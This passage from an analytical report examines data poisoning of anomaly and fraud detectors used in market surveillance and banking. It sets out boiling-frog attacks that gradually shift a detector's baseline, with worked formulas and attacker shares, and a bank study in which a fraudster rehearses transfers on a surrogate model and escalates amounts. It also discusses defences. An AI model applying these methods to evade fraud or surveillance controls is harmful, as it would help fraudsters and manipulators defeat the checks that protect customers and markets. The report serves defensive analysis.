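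The guidance is also not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also announced that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, so further guidance may follow. Because the guidance is for banks, it does not cover exchanges, FINRA, the SEC or independent brokerage firms. It therefore does not apply to the surveillance models that cover the most market activity.

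Regulation SCI, an SEC rule adopted in 2014, applies to exchanges and FINRA and explicitly includes systems that support market surveillance. It requires written policies to protect the integrity and security of these systems, and an institution could reasonably treat altered training data as a failure of integrity. But the rule predates the surveillance models described here and has no specific requirements for labels, training sets or retraining.

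The most detailed official advice on training data is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes, signing approved changes to data and restricting access. The advice is general enough for an exchange to apply to a surveillance model, but following it is voluntary. It also focuses on whether data is authentic, so it does little to address genuine but misleading orders.

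The EU's AI Act is unusual among binding laws in mentioning data poisoning. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it omits trade surveillance at exchanges and brokerage firms. The Act may therefore require a European bank to protect its credit model from poisoning, but not the model it uses to monitor its traders.

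## Slowly shifting a model's picture of normal trading

A trader can gradually mislead a surveillance model using genuine orders. An anomaly detector that retrains on recent data adjusts to the activity it recently classified as normal. The trader can send slightly unusual orders, wait for the next retraining, and repeat with slightly more unusual ones until the model classifies the planned manipulation as normal. Security researchers often call this a boiling frog attack, because no single step is large enough to raise an alert.

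The attacker's share, meaning the trader's share of the relevant training data, largely determines how far the model's picture of normal trading shifts. The reason is easiest to see in a detector simple enough to analyse by hand.

### A detector with a centre and a radius

Suppose a detector describes each record as a list of features x, averages n past records to get a centre c, and flags any record that lies farther than a radius r from that centre:

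$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } \lVert x - c\rVert > r.$$

Suppose the detector uses a single feature, the percentage of an account's daily order volume that is cancelled. If the centre is 40 percent and the radius is 30 points, the detector flags any day above 70 percent. The trader in the layering example at the start cancelled 96 percent, which is 56 points, or 1.87 radii, from the centre. The trader therefore has to move the centre up by 26 points, or 0.87 radii, before the detector stops flagging a day like that.

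The best poisoned example lies exactly on the edge, in the direction of the planned manipulation. A record nearer the centre shifts the centre less, while one beyond the edge raises an alert and is left out of training, since the calculation assumes that the team trains only on activity that raised no alerts. The edge moves with the centre, so each poisoned example can be a little more extreme than the one before.

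A new record moves an average of N records by 1/N of its distance from that average. If the detector never forgets anything and only the adversary adds data, N grows by one each time. After i poisoned examples, the centre has moved by this many radii:

$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad i \approx n\left(e^{D} - 1\right).$$

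With 10,000 initial records, moving the centre by one radius takes about 17,200 poisoned examples, and moving it by three takes about 191,000.

A detector that keeps every past record adapts very slowly to real changes in trading, so a team is more likely to keep a fixed number of records and drop an old one whenever a new one arrives. If the removals don't move the centre on average, as with random deletion, each poisoned example moves it by the full r/n. After i poisoned examples, the centre has shifted by D = i/n radii, so with n = 10,000, it takes 10,000 examples to shift it by one radius and 30,000 to shift it by three.

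In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) derive both results and prove that placing examples on the edge is optimal in these two cases. Dropping the oldest record, which they treat as essentially equivalent to random deletion, helps the adversary somewhat more at first because the records that leave are honest ones from around the original centre. During the first n examples, the shift after i examples is (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 radii, which reaches one radius after about 6,900 examples. A model that retrains on the latest few months of trading also drops its oldest records.

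In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the detector's centre moved steadily even when each new record replaced the most similar old one, a rule that might seem safer because it keeps the training data diverse. The centre moved faster when the records had many features.

### Honest trading pulls the centre back

Other people's records normally arrive alongside the adversary's. Let v be the attacker's share, and suppose that honest records still average out at the original centre. Once the centre has moved by D radii, the adversary's records lie at D + 1. The centre stops moving when it equals the average of what is coming in:

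$$D = v(D+1) + (1-v)\cdot 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

A share of 5 percent therefore moves the centre by about 0.05 radii, and a share of 50 percent moves it by one radius. Continuing for longer does not move it any further. The detector's edge in the chosen direction ends up r/(1 − v) from the original centre, so in the cancellation example a trader with a 5 percent share raises the limit from 70 percent to 71.6. The trader would need a share of 46 percent to get the 96 percent day accepted.

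Kloft and Laskov reach the same limit for a fixed window, and also show how quickly the centre approaches it. If i now counts all new records, honest and poisoned, the expected shift is

$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-v}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

Suppose the window holds 10,000 records and the adversary supplies 5 percent of new records. After 10,000 new records, 500 of them from the adversary, the shift is 0.032 radii, or about three-fifths of the maximum.

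This limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest records. As the centre moves, some honest activity falls outside the radius and drops out of the training data, which raises the attacker's share of what remains. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new records are the attacker's. If the detector rejects 450 of the 900 honest ones, the attacker's share rises from 10 to 18 percent, and the greatest possible shift from 0.11 radii to at least 0.22.

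To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov propose watching the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a cap, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the model and stops updating it. With a cap of 0.5 percent and an attacker's share of 5 percent, the shift is at most 0.058 radii by their formula, barely more than before. They suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false alarm rate before training on the data.

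### Whose trading sets the baseline

The attacker's share depends on which records the team averages. The table applies the limit to two examples from the previous section, the trader who sends a million messages a day and the thinly traded stock, and to two narrower cases.

| Records behind the baseline | Attacker's share | Greatest shift, in radii |
|---|---|---|
| All US market events in a day | 0.00016% | 0.0000016 |
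| One thinly traded stock, with 500 of 5,000 order sequences from the trader | 10% | 0.11 |
| One stock in which the trader supplies half of the activity | 50% | 1 |
| The trader's own account | 100% | No limit |

A trader has almost no influence on a market-wide baseline but completely controls one built from their own account. Surveillance teams still have good reasons to use narrow baselines. A market maker may cancel 95 percent of its orders every day, while a pension fund cancels few. A market-wide average would flag the market maker constantly and might miss a sudden change in the fund's behaviour.

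When a baseline covers only one account, the detector's memory determines how long the attack takes. Suppose the cancellation detector averages the account's last 250 trading days. Moving the centre by 0.87 radii would take about 217 days if the detector dropped a random day for each new one, or about 156 if it always dropped the oldest. A trader who expects to manipulate the market for years might accept that delay.

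The surveillance team can make the attack harder by comparing each account with its own past and with a group of similar customers. A trader who supplies one fortieth of the group's records can move the group's centre by only 0.026 radii, so a change slow enough to pass the comparison with the account's past should fail the comparison with the group. This requires a large group in which the trader does not control several members.

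Another option is not to retrain the model. Chen and Hybinette's options detector was trained only on pre-2024 data, so nothing a trader did in 2024 could have changed it. However, a fixed model becomes less accurate as trading changes.

### Tests on network traffic

Kloft and Laskov checked their formulas on an intrusion detector for web servers. They used 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST, and 69 attacks of 20 kinds generated with a security testing tool. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and measured its distance from the average request.

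In the first experiment, the adversary controlled all new data, as a trader controls the data behind their own account's baseline. The detector had 250 training records, and the adversary never had to replace more than 35 percent of them to get an attack accepted.

They then calculated what share of the traffic each kind of attack would require if honest requests kept arriving. The results ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 percent, although the paper's text gives a looser range of 5 to 20. They tested one attack, which had a predicted threshold of 15.2 percent, at several shares. It failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16, so the formula was accurate, at least for this detector and attack.

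These shares are low because the attacks were already close to normal. They lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge, and the researchers had adjusted them to match the common attributes of ordinary requests. The layering day in the cancellation example lies 0.87 radii beyond the edge, so it needs a much larger share. The adversary could also hide poison in extra content that some web requests can carry and the server ignores, but exchanges don't ignore any part of an order.

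An adversary can also widen the range of variation that a model treats as normal without shifting its centre. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates poisoning techniques against a network traffic detector that uses principal component analysis, and presents a defence. This method finds the few directions in which data vary most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and flags large movements in any other. If the adversary adds traffic that fluctuates in the direction of a planned attack, the method may eventually treat that direction as normal too.

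The same attack could in principle work on an order book. Suppose the volume at the best price has a variance of 100, and the volume several levels away has a variance of 4. A detector that keeps only the direction of greatest variance will treat changes at the best price as normal and changes deeper in the book as suspicious. A trader whose own orders pushed the deeper variance above 100 would reverse this. Variance grows with the square of a fluctuation's size, so a few large fluctuations raise it more than many small ones, but they are also more likely to trigger alerts.

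### Tests on autoencoders in water plants

A deep network has no single centre for an attacker to shift, so the formulas above don't apply directly. The closest experiments on deep anomaly detectors come from industrial control, where autoencoders monitor sensors for signs of a cyber attack. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore with 51 sensor and actuator signals. In a typical attack, a false sensor reading shows a full tank as nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

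The experiment assumed an adversary who could falsify one sensor's readings and knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. Only readings that raised no alert went into the training data. The adversary's task was to choose a set of poisoned examples P that would make the retrained autoencoder reconstruct the planned attack accurately:

$$\min_{P}\; L\big(x_{\text{attack}},\, w^{*}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^{*}(P) = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(T \cup P,\, w\big).$$

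Here T is the clean training data, the second expression is ordinary training on the clean and poisoned data together, and L is the reconstruction error on the planned attack. The poisoned examples also had to avoid raising alerts or making the retrained model start flagging normal readings.

The researchers tried two ways to solve this problem. The simpler one, interpolation, starts from normal readings and moves in steps towards the attack readings. If a step raises an alert, the program takes a smaller one; otherwise it retrains the detector and continues from there. The other method, back-gradient optimisation, runs the training process backwards to calculate how a small change to a poisoned example would alter the model's final weights, and therefore its error on the attack.

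None of the ten attacks on the autoencoder succeeded at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the false readings, four attacks went undetected. One of these needed no poison because its error was already below the alert threshold, and halving the threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that these detectors were robust, and suggested that the physical relationships between sensors were one reason.

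A later paper with the same lead author, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), reached a much less comforting result. It tested seven SWaT attacks on autoencoders that monitored three or four signals each. Interpolation succeeded for six of the seven at every input length tested, using between 1 and 39 poisoned examples, each a whole stretch of readings. For the seventh, a slow lowering of a reported water level, it succeeded only at the shortest input length with a strict alert threshold. With the default threshold, one or two poisoned examples were enough at any length.

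The size of the attacks may explain much of the difference. The 2020 experiment used the false readings as the plant had recorded them, and some were far outside the range of the training data; one reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. In 2022 the researchers instead added attacks to normal recordings, and no change was larger than the sensor's whole normal range. The centroid calculation is consistent with this explanation, since the amount of poison required grows with the distance between normal activity and the attack. The researchers also found in 2022 that the threshold could have been much lower without causing false alarms on the SWaT data, so a careful operator could have made the attacks harder.

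An outside trader would not know the model's design, so it matters whether poison made for one model works on another. Kravchik and colleagues tested this on artificial signals:

| What differed in the target model | Result |
|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Poison transferred in 13 cases to one alternative and in 9 to another |
| Input length | Poison made for short inputs usually worked on longer ones, but rarely the reverse |
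| Type of network (convolutional instead of autoencoder) | Failed in all 70 settings |

The paper reports 32 successful poisonings in the test of training algorithms, which gives transfer rates of 40 and 28 percent. Its results table shows only 16 successes, so the true rates may be twice as high. Even when poisoning failed against the convolutional network, the network's error on the attack fell by about as much as the autoencoder's, but it stayed above the alert threshold.

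### From sensors to order books

Order books lack the physical laws that tie a tank's water level to the flow through its pipes. Lin and Yang describe order-book data as noisy and fast-moving, with uneven gaps between price levels. They argue that because normal trading varies, models trained only to reconstruct their input have difficulty telling it apart from manipulation. A detector that models normal trading may therefore need a wide margin to avoid constant false alerts. A wider margin leaves more manipulation undetected even without poisoning, and it lets each poisoned example move the model farther.

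Adding features may also help less than adding sensors did in the water plant, where the adversary didn't control the values that the extra sensors reported. A trader can shift all the features computed from their own orders at once, in the direction they want. Features that depend on other participants, such as whether the price moved after the orders appeared and who traded as a result, should be harder to steer.

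Other traders also react to poisoned orders. If a trader posts large orders so that such orders come to look normal, others may fill them, copy them or withdraw from the market, and the resulting record may differ from what the trader intended. The 2022 study raised the same issue for industrial plants, where the controller responds to false readings in ways that can expose or weaken the poison.

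An outside trader knows much less about the model than the adversary in these experiments. Kloft and Laskov assume that the adversary knows the trained model, because someone who can watch a server's traffic can build nearly the same detector. A trader can watch the public order book but can't see other customers' account codes, the surveillance team's features or its threshold. If the trader places examples only halfway to the edge to be safe, the greatest shift also halves, from 0.11 radii to 0.056 for a 10 percent share.

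There is still little evidence on poisoning over many retraining rounds in markets. Lin and Yang's order-book data cover a single day, which is too short to show how a model's baseline moves from month to month. A June 2026 survey by Zeng and colleagues lists manipulation that persists across model updates as an open problem in financial AI.

### Telling poison from a change in the market

Normal trading also changes for legitimate reasons, and these changes can be much larger than those a poisoner causes. If the baseline of the detector centred on 40 percent cancellations averages 10,000 independent daily records from many accounts, with a standard deviation of 15 points, chance would typically move that average by about 0.15 points in an unchanging market. A trader with a 5 percent share could move it by 1.6 points, which the team would easily notice in such a market. But if a volatile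 month makes honest traders cancel more and raises the average by 15 points, a further 1.6 points will be hard to see.

The volatile month also makes poisoning easier. Once the detector has retrained on it, the centre is at 55 percent and the edge at 85. The 96 percent day is then 11 points beyond the edge, and the share needed to get it accepted falls from 46 percent to 27. A trader could wait for such a month before starting to poison the data.

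Market changes can also undo the poison. Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time their methods could make the detector accept almost any attack on artificial signals, but they considered this impractical because ordinary drift would make the poison ineffective and a human operator might notice. If a detector keeps only its n most recent records, the last poisoned example is dropped after n new records arrive. The trader must therefore keep adding poison until the manipulation begins, and a calm month might move the centre back.

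Kloft and Laskov's cap on false alarms works less well under these conditions. Crashes and major news produce many unusual but honest orders, which would push the false alarm rate above the cap. The system would then stop updating just when the model most needed to adapt. The cap also requires a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate, which depends on knowing which activity is honest. In surveillance, this is often uncertain because good labels are scarce.

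Comparing a stock with similar ones is more useful. If cancellations rise by about 15 points in 20 comparable stocks and by 25 points in another, the extra 10 points need an explanation, which could be company news or one trader with a large share of the activity. The comparison catches large shifts better than small ones because cancellations rarely change by exactly the same amount across comparable stocks.

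The team can also recompute the centre repeatedly, leaving out one customer's records each time. In the example, leaving out the poisoner would lower the centre by 1.6 points, whether or not the rest of the market had changed. An honest market maker with unusual orders could have the same effect, so a large shift is a reason to examine a customer but not enough to accuse them.

Finally, the team can keep an older version of the model running beside the new one. An order sequence that the old model flags and the new one accepts shows where the definition of normal has changed, and an analyst can check whether the change makes sense. A volatile month may produce thousands of these sequences, most of them harmless, so the analyst could start with those where a single customer supplied much of the data that changed the model.

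## A bank experiment in which undetected fraud became training data

A detector that learns from labelled cases can also drift if the institution labels every unflagged case as legitimate. The closest detailed test of this problem in finance comes from the Politecnico di Milano. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated a fraudster attacking six fraud detectors trained on an Italian bank's transfers. The fraudster stole about €42,000 to €388,000 from thirty customers in two months with limited knowledge of the detector, and the total reached €1.03 million with full knowledge.

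It is unclear how much of this money the fraudster gained through poisoning. A missed fraud entered both the training data and the customer's payment history, which the bank uses to calculate the detector's inputs for the next transfer. Either change could make the next fraud easier, and the study did not measure their effects separately.

### How a missed fraud becomes a legitimate example

The fraudster starts with access to some customers' online banking, gained through phishing or malware. They can see a customer's past transfers and send new ones, and they choose the amount, the timing and the number of transfers. They cannot change the bank's labels. The attack then repeats four steps:

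1. The fraudster studies the customer's past transfers and drafts a fraud that resembles them in size and timing.
2. They score the draft on a surrogate model, their own imitation of the bank's detector. If the score is too high, they lower the amount and try again. They drop the draft if the amount becomes too small to be worth stealing.
3. They send the transfer. If the detector flags it, the bank puts the account on hold and the fraudster loses that victim. Otherwise the money leaves, and the bank stores the transfer as legitimate.
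4. After one or two weeks the bank retrains the detector on its stored transfers, including the missed frauds. The fraudster then returns to the remaining victims with larger and more frequent transfers.

Missed frauds can affect the retrained model because they are labelled legitimate, and a classifier learns roughly what fraction of similar examples were labelled fraud. Suppose 100 training examples resemble a planned fraud of €3,000, and 60 of them are labelled fraud. The model gives the planned fraud a score of about 0.60, and with a threshold of 0.50 the bank stops it. If the fraudster first gets 50 frauds of €2,000 past the detector, and the model treats them as similar to the larger one, the fraction falls to 60 in 150 after retraining. The score falls to about 0.40, and the €3,000 fraud goes through. The fraudster has to deceive the detector to obtain each wrong label, unlike an insider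 who could choose which labels to falsify.

The simulation assumes that a fraud is discovered only if the detector flags it. Paladini and colleagues justify this by saying that bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. Even if so, a customer who loses several thousand euros has good reason to complain, and the bank could then correct the label before the next retraining. It is unlikely that all thirty customers would go two months without checking their balances, so the experiment probably overstates how many missed frauds would keep the wrong label in a real bank.

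### The bank's transfers and the six detectors

The researchers had two sets of real transfers from the same bank. The newer set, from October 2014 to February 2015, provided the bank's training data and the thirty victims. The fraudster trained the surrogate on the older set, from December 2012 to September 2013.

The newer set contained 475,767 transfers, of which about 1 percent, or 4,800, were fraudulent. At most 627 of those were real frauds from the bank's records. The researchers generated the rest with a procedure that banking experts had validated. It imitates two common schemes, in which criminals either steal a customer's credentials or use malware to redirect the customer's own transfer. The detectors therefore learned to recognize fraud mostly from examples created by the same group that designed the attack.

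The six detectors used different methods:

- **Logistic regression** is the simple weighted sum described in the first section.
- **A support vector machine (SVM)** separates frauds from legitimate transfers with a boundary, here a flat one, that leaves as wide a margin as possible.
- **A random forest** combines the verdicts of many decision trees, here 40.
- **XGBoost** also uses decision trees, here 32 small ones, but trains each to correct the errors of those before it.
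- **The neural network** had two hidden layers of 32 units each.
- **The active-learning detector** combined the random forest with an autoencoder.

The researchers calculated up to 174 features from each transfer, then kept the most useful ones for each detector. Many of the features summarise the customer's recent payments, such as the number of transfers in the past week. The fraudster can't set these features directly and has to search for a transfer that produces harmless-looking values. Researchers developed many such attacks on images, where an adversary can change the pixels directly. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) finds that researchers and practitioners have not settled how to apply these techniques in other fields.

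All six detectors caught more than 90 percent of ordinary frauds, but at most 21 percent of their alerts were correct. The researchers had tuned them on the assumption that one missed fraud was about as bad as a hundred false alarms. The neural network would have wrongly flagged about 7,800 of the roughly 170,000 transfers in the last two months of data. A bank with fewer analysts might have to use a detector that raises fewer alerts, and that detector would presumably be easier to attack.

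### Rehearsing frauds on a surrogate model

In all runs where the fraudster had limited knowledge, their surrogate was an XGBoost model. In the black-box runs, the fraudster did not know which features the bank used or how often it retrained. In the gray-box runs, they knew both, but not the algorithm or the training data. In the white-box runs, they knew everything, so their surrogate was an exact copy of the detector.

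Even the black-box fraudster had more than half a million labelled transfers from the bank they were attacking and some of each victim's payment history. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that such a dataset would be hard to obtain, because banks do not publish their data. They also list the shared origin of the two datasets as a limitation.

When the fraudster had limited knowledge, the surrogate accepted only 9 to 18 percent of the drafts. The bank's detector then missed between 49 and 83 percent of the transfers the fraudster sent. At rates of 12 and 70 percent, for example, 1,000 drafts would yield 120 transfers, 84 of them undetected. The same detectors missed fewer than 10 percent of ordinary frauds, so testing drafts on the surrogate and imitating customers together helped the fraudster. The surrogate's separate contribution is unknown because the study has no runs in which the fraudster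 imitated customers without one.

Knowing the detector's features and retraining schedule did not consistently help the fraudster. Against the XGBoost detector, for example, the gray-box fraudster stole at most €190,000, while the black-box fraudster stole up to €265,000. Keeping these details secret therefore gave the bank little protection, at least against someone who already had its old transfers. A fraudster who had to train the surrogate on another bank's data might have stolen much less.

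### What the fraudster stole

The researchers tried a cautious, a medium and a greedy strategy, which differed mainly in how fast the amounts rose. The table shows the range across strategies when the bank retrained every two weeks. Each underlying figure averages three runs with thirty victims each, and the limited-knowledge columns cover the black-box and gray-box runs.

| Detector | Legitimate transfers wrongly flagged | Stolen with limited knowledge | Victims protected with limited knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge |
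|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 7.3% | €42,000–105,000 | 84–91% | €265,000–347,000 |
| Active learning | 9.4% | €47,000–63,000 | 83–90% | €213,000–328,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €117,000–265,000 | 62–77% | €363,000–468,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €218,000–310,000 | 54–80% | €461,000–555,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €188,000–388,000 | 53–70% | €362,000–871,000 |
| SVM | 4.4% | €187,000–350,000 | 57–67% | €836,000–1,029,000 |

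A victim counts as protected once the detector flags a fraud against them, even if the fraudster has already taken money from the account. This explains how fraudsters could still steal €310,000 in one setting where the neural network protected 80 percent of the victims. When the detector caught frauds, the median time from the start of the attack to detection ranged from under three days to 16 days.

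The random forest and the active-learning detector limited the losses best, but they raised the most false alarms, so some of their advantage may come from flagging more transfers. A fairer comparison would set all six detectors to the same false alarm rate before the attack.

The fraudster with full knowledge of the detector was never caught. The experiment's design guaranteed this, because the fraudster sent only transfers that an exact copy of the detector had already accepted. These runs are therefore useful mainly as a worst-case estimate.

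### How little data the fraudster added

The study's tables give a poisoning rate, which is the number of successful frauds divided by the number of transfers in the dataset. An entry of 135.20% under the heading "10⁻⁴" means 0.0135 percent of transfers. In the limited-knowledge runs, the rate was about 0.01 to 0.02 percent, or 55 to 114 frauds per run among 475,767 transfers. With full knowledge, it was between 0.02 and 0.04 percent, or about 100 to 200 frauds.

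These shares are much smaller than the 5 to 15 percent that an attacker needed to shift Kloft and Laskov's web server detector. The bank gave recent transfers more weight in training, but a new transfer counted only about twice as much as one from four months earlier. The missed frauds were also few compared with the roughly 4,800 correctly labeled frauds.

The fraudulent transfers made up a much larger share of an individual victim's history than of the training set. The average customer in the newer dataset made about eight transfers in four months. In the run with 114 successful frauds, the fraudster added an average of nearly four per victim, so roughly a third of a typical victim's recorded payments could have been fraudulent. If the detector depends heavily on a customer's own history, those few transfers could strongly affect its decisions despite their small share of the training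 set.

### A changed model or a changed customer history

A customer's history can make fraud easier even if the bank never retrains the model. Suppose a fixed rule flags any transfer of more than twice the customer's average over the past 30 days, and the customer has made four transfers of €1,000 each. The fraudster sends three transfers in quick succession:

| Fraud | Customer's average beforehand | Limit | Result |
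|---|---|---|---|
| €1,900 | €1,000 | €2,000 | Accepted |
| €2,300 | €1,180 | €2,360 | Accepted |
| €2,700 | €1,367 | €2,733 | Accepted |

The rule would have stopped a €2,700 transfer on the first day, but it accepts one later because the earlier frauds have raised the customer's average. This resembles the attack on an account's own baseline in the previous section, except that here the baseline is one of the model's inputs.

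All six Milan detectors received the number and total value of the customer's transfers in the past week, and two also received the difference between the new amount and the customer's 30-day average. The researchers left known frauds out of these calculations, but frauds the bank had missed stayed in. An accepted fraud therefore affected the victim's features immediately, up to two weeks before it could affect the model. This could also hurt the fraudster, because a second large transfer in the same week raises the weekly total and may look more suspicious.

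To separate the two effects, one would repeat the attack under four conditions:

| | Missed frauds stay in customer histories | Missed frauds removed from histories |
|---|---|---|
| **Model retrains on missed frauds** | Both effects | Changed model only |
| **Model frozen** | Changed history only | Neither effect |

Paladini and colleagues report results only for the first condition. (A frozen model also falls behind honest changes in spending, so it would be worth adding a run in which the bank retrains with every missed fraud correctly labelled.)

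The closest the experiment came to a control was comparing weekly retraining with retraining every two weeks. The schedule made no substantial difference in most settings. The exception was the neural network facing a fully informed fraudster, who stole €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with retraining every two weeks. The fraudster waited for each retraining before starting a new round, so the weekly schedule also gave them twice as many chances to raise the amounts. That could explain the larger thefts even if retraining itself did not help the fraudster.

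The growth in thefts is not good evidence of poisoning either, because the fraudster's strategies called for increases. The total stolen rose by an average of 21 to 128 percent a week when the fraudster had limited knowledge. The cautious strategy aimed to raise amounts by at least 20 percent each round, and the greedy one by at least 40 percent. Showing that poisoning made the larger thefts possible would require submitting the same transfers to a detector that had not been trained on the earlier thefts.

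Two other results suggest that retraining may have played only a modest part. The greedy strategy stole the most in nine of the twelve limited-knowledge comparisons, although a patient fraudster should gain more from a model that drifts slowly. But the cautious strategy also had a lower cap on each increase, which limited its takings. In one test of the countermeasure described below, the fraudster got only about 14 frauds per run past the SVM, yet the weekly total grew by an average of 256 percent. Fourteen records seem too few to have moved the model's boundary very far, but the percentage starts from a small base, so it could have varied widely by chance.

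The stolen sums therefore measure the combined effect of evasion, altered histories and retraining. If altered histories accounted for most of the losses, a bank that stopped retraining would still lose nearly as much. It would need to remove suspected frauds from customers' histories as well as from the training set, and perhaps compare large transfers with an older part of the history from before the fraud began.

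### Training on imitation frauds

The countermeasure tries to train the detector on stealthy frauds before a real fraudster attempts any. At each retraining, the bank first trains a preliminary model. The bank then turns random legitimate transfers into imitation frauds by changing the details a thief could not easily copy, such as the receiving account and the customer's network connection. It keeps the amount and time the same because a careful thief would imitate those.

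In the paper's example, a customer sends €3,100 to an Italian account and confirms the payment by text message. The imitation fraud has the same amount and timestamp, but the money goes to a Spanish account, the connection comes from a different network, and there is no text confirmation. If the preliminary model classifies this imitation as legitimate, the bank labels it as fraud, substitutes it for the original payment in the training set, and then trains the final model. The bank discards imitations that the preliminary model already detects.

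The table shows the change in the amount stolen, averaged over the three strategies.

| Detector | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| SVM | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% |

These are large reductions for most of the detectors. The fully informed fraudster stole less, despite being able to rehearse on a copy of the strengthened detector, because fewer drafts could get past it and fewer victims could be robbed undetected. The fraudster's average takings still ranged from €89,000 against the random forest to €326,000 against the neural network.

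This protection also increased false alarms by 13 to 83 percent, depending on the detector. For a detector that already raised 8,000 false alarms in two months, that would mean about 1,100 to 6,600 more.

The reductions may also be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose how many imitation frauds to use for each detector by measuring its errors on frauds from their own earlier white-box attacks, but a bank would not have a collection of successful frauds from the attacker it was about to face. The fraudster also kept using the same strategies after the bank strengthened its detector, whereas a real one might look for a new approach. Paladini and colleagues leave tests against such an adaptive attacker to future work.

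The countermeasure worked mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim. The researchers acknowledge that once one got through, the strengthened detectors were less effective against the larger frauds that followed. The imitation frauds used in training keep the amounts of ordinary transfers, so they give the detector few examples of gradual escalation. The researchers suggest making the imitations of later frauds more realistic, for example by raising the amounts over time.

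Active learning benefited least from the countermeasure, which increased the loss to a cautious black-box fraudster from about €47,000 to €61,000, or 32 percent. The paper's introduction presents the 32 percent figure as the smallest reduction, but the results table shows an increase. With weekly retraining, the worst increase was 39 percent. This detector was already one of the hardest to attack, which left less room for improvement but would not explain a higher loss.

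Paladini and colleagues also tested two filters for removing anomalous examples from the training data, one based on an autoencoder and the other on distances to a sample of transfers. Neither helped consistently, because the missed frauds resembled the customers' ordinary payments. Across the detectors and levels of knowledge, the change in the average amount stolen ranged from a 32 percent fall to a 46 percent rise. They attribute these swings to the fraudster selecting different victims in each simulation.

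If so, the failed filters give a rough idea of the noise in the whole experiment. The 32 percent rise for active learning and many of the differences between strategies are within the range that a different set of victims could produce. The near-total protection of XGBoost is well outside that range. So is the gap between the SVM and the random forest, since the greedy black-box fraudster stole more than five times as much from the SVM. A version of adversarial training from image recognition, which the researchers tried only on the neural network, changed the losses by between −6 and +13 percent, too little to separate from noise.

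### A fraudster with several surrogates

In a related 2021–22 master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura looked for a stronger attack, building on an earlier thesis by Monti, who co-wrote the 2023 paper. Monti's fraudster used a single model as the surrogate. Ventura combined several, reasoning that one model is unlikely to replicate an unknown detector well. Ventura's fraudster could also fake more details of a transfer, including the customer's network address and whether a text message had confirmed the payment.

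The attacks targeted eight detectors trained on the same bank's transfers. When the fraudster had partial knowledge of the detector, the detection rate was between 0 and 50 percent, whereas in Monti's experiments it had always been above 58 percent. A fraudster with no knowledge of the detector could stay hidden for more than 30 days when sending money within Italy, and for 3 to 30 days when sending it abroad, since the detectors were more likely to flag foreign transfers.

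A fully informed fraudster using a cautious strategy stole the most, between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy, depending on the detector. Monti's fraudster stole at most €750,000 in the same setting, despite having thirty victims to Ventura's fifteen. A fully informed fraudster has an exact copy of the detector in both studies, so better surrogates can't explain the difference. The ability to fake more details probably helped, and the choice of victims may have too. Ventura considered only customers with at least four transfers in the month before the attack, just 8,710 of some 58,500, and busy accounts give a fraudster more payments to imitate.

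The detectors in the thesis had performed very well on ordinary fraud. The best, an active-learning system, missed 12 of 2,323 frauds in testing and raised 3,518 false alarms on nearly 377,000 legitimate transfers. A fully informed fraudster still stole at least about €975,000, whichever detector was in use. High scores on a standard test set are therefore weak evidence of security, particularly when most of the test frauds are synthetic and follow the same patterns as the training frauds.

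Ventura also found that raising only the amounts worked better than raising the number of transfers, which was harder to do and easier to detect. This supports tracking how a customer's payments grow over several months as well as scoring each one. As in the 2023 paper, though, accepted frauds in the thesis's attack enter both the training set and the customer's history, so a larger theft does not by itself show that the model was more heavily poisoned.

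### From bank transfers to order books

The same loop could arise at an exchange that labels every order sequence without an alert as legitimate. The Milan assumptions suit markets better than banks in one respect, because a bank customer can see that money is missing, but a trader who bought shares at a slightly worse price because of layering may never know. With fewer complaints to correct the labels, missed manipulation could remain in the training data for years.

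Surveillance models may also use an account's recent trading as an input, such as its usual order size or cancellation rate. A trader could then change that history without waiting for the model to be retrained or having to work around a victim's genuine payments.

The surrogate would be much harder to build, because an outside trader has nothing like the Milan fraudster's labelled transfers from the target bank. The trader also gets worse feedback, learning little when a regulator doesn't respond, whereas a fraudster soon finds out whether the bank has let a transfer through or put the account on hold.

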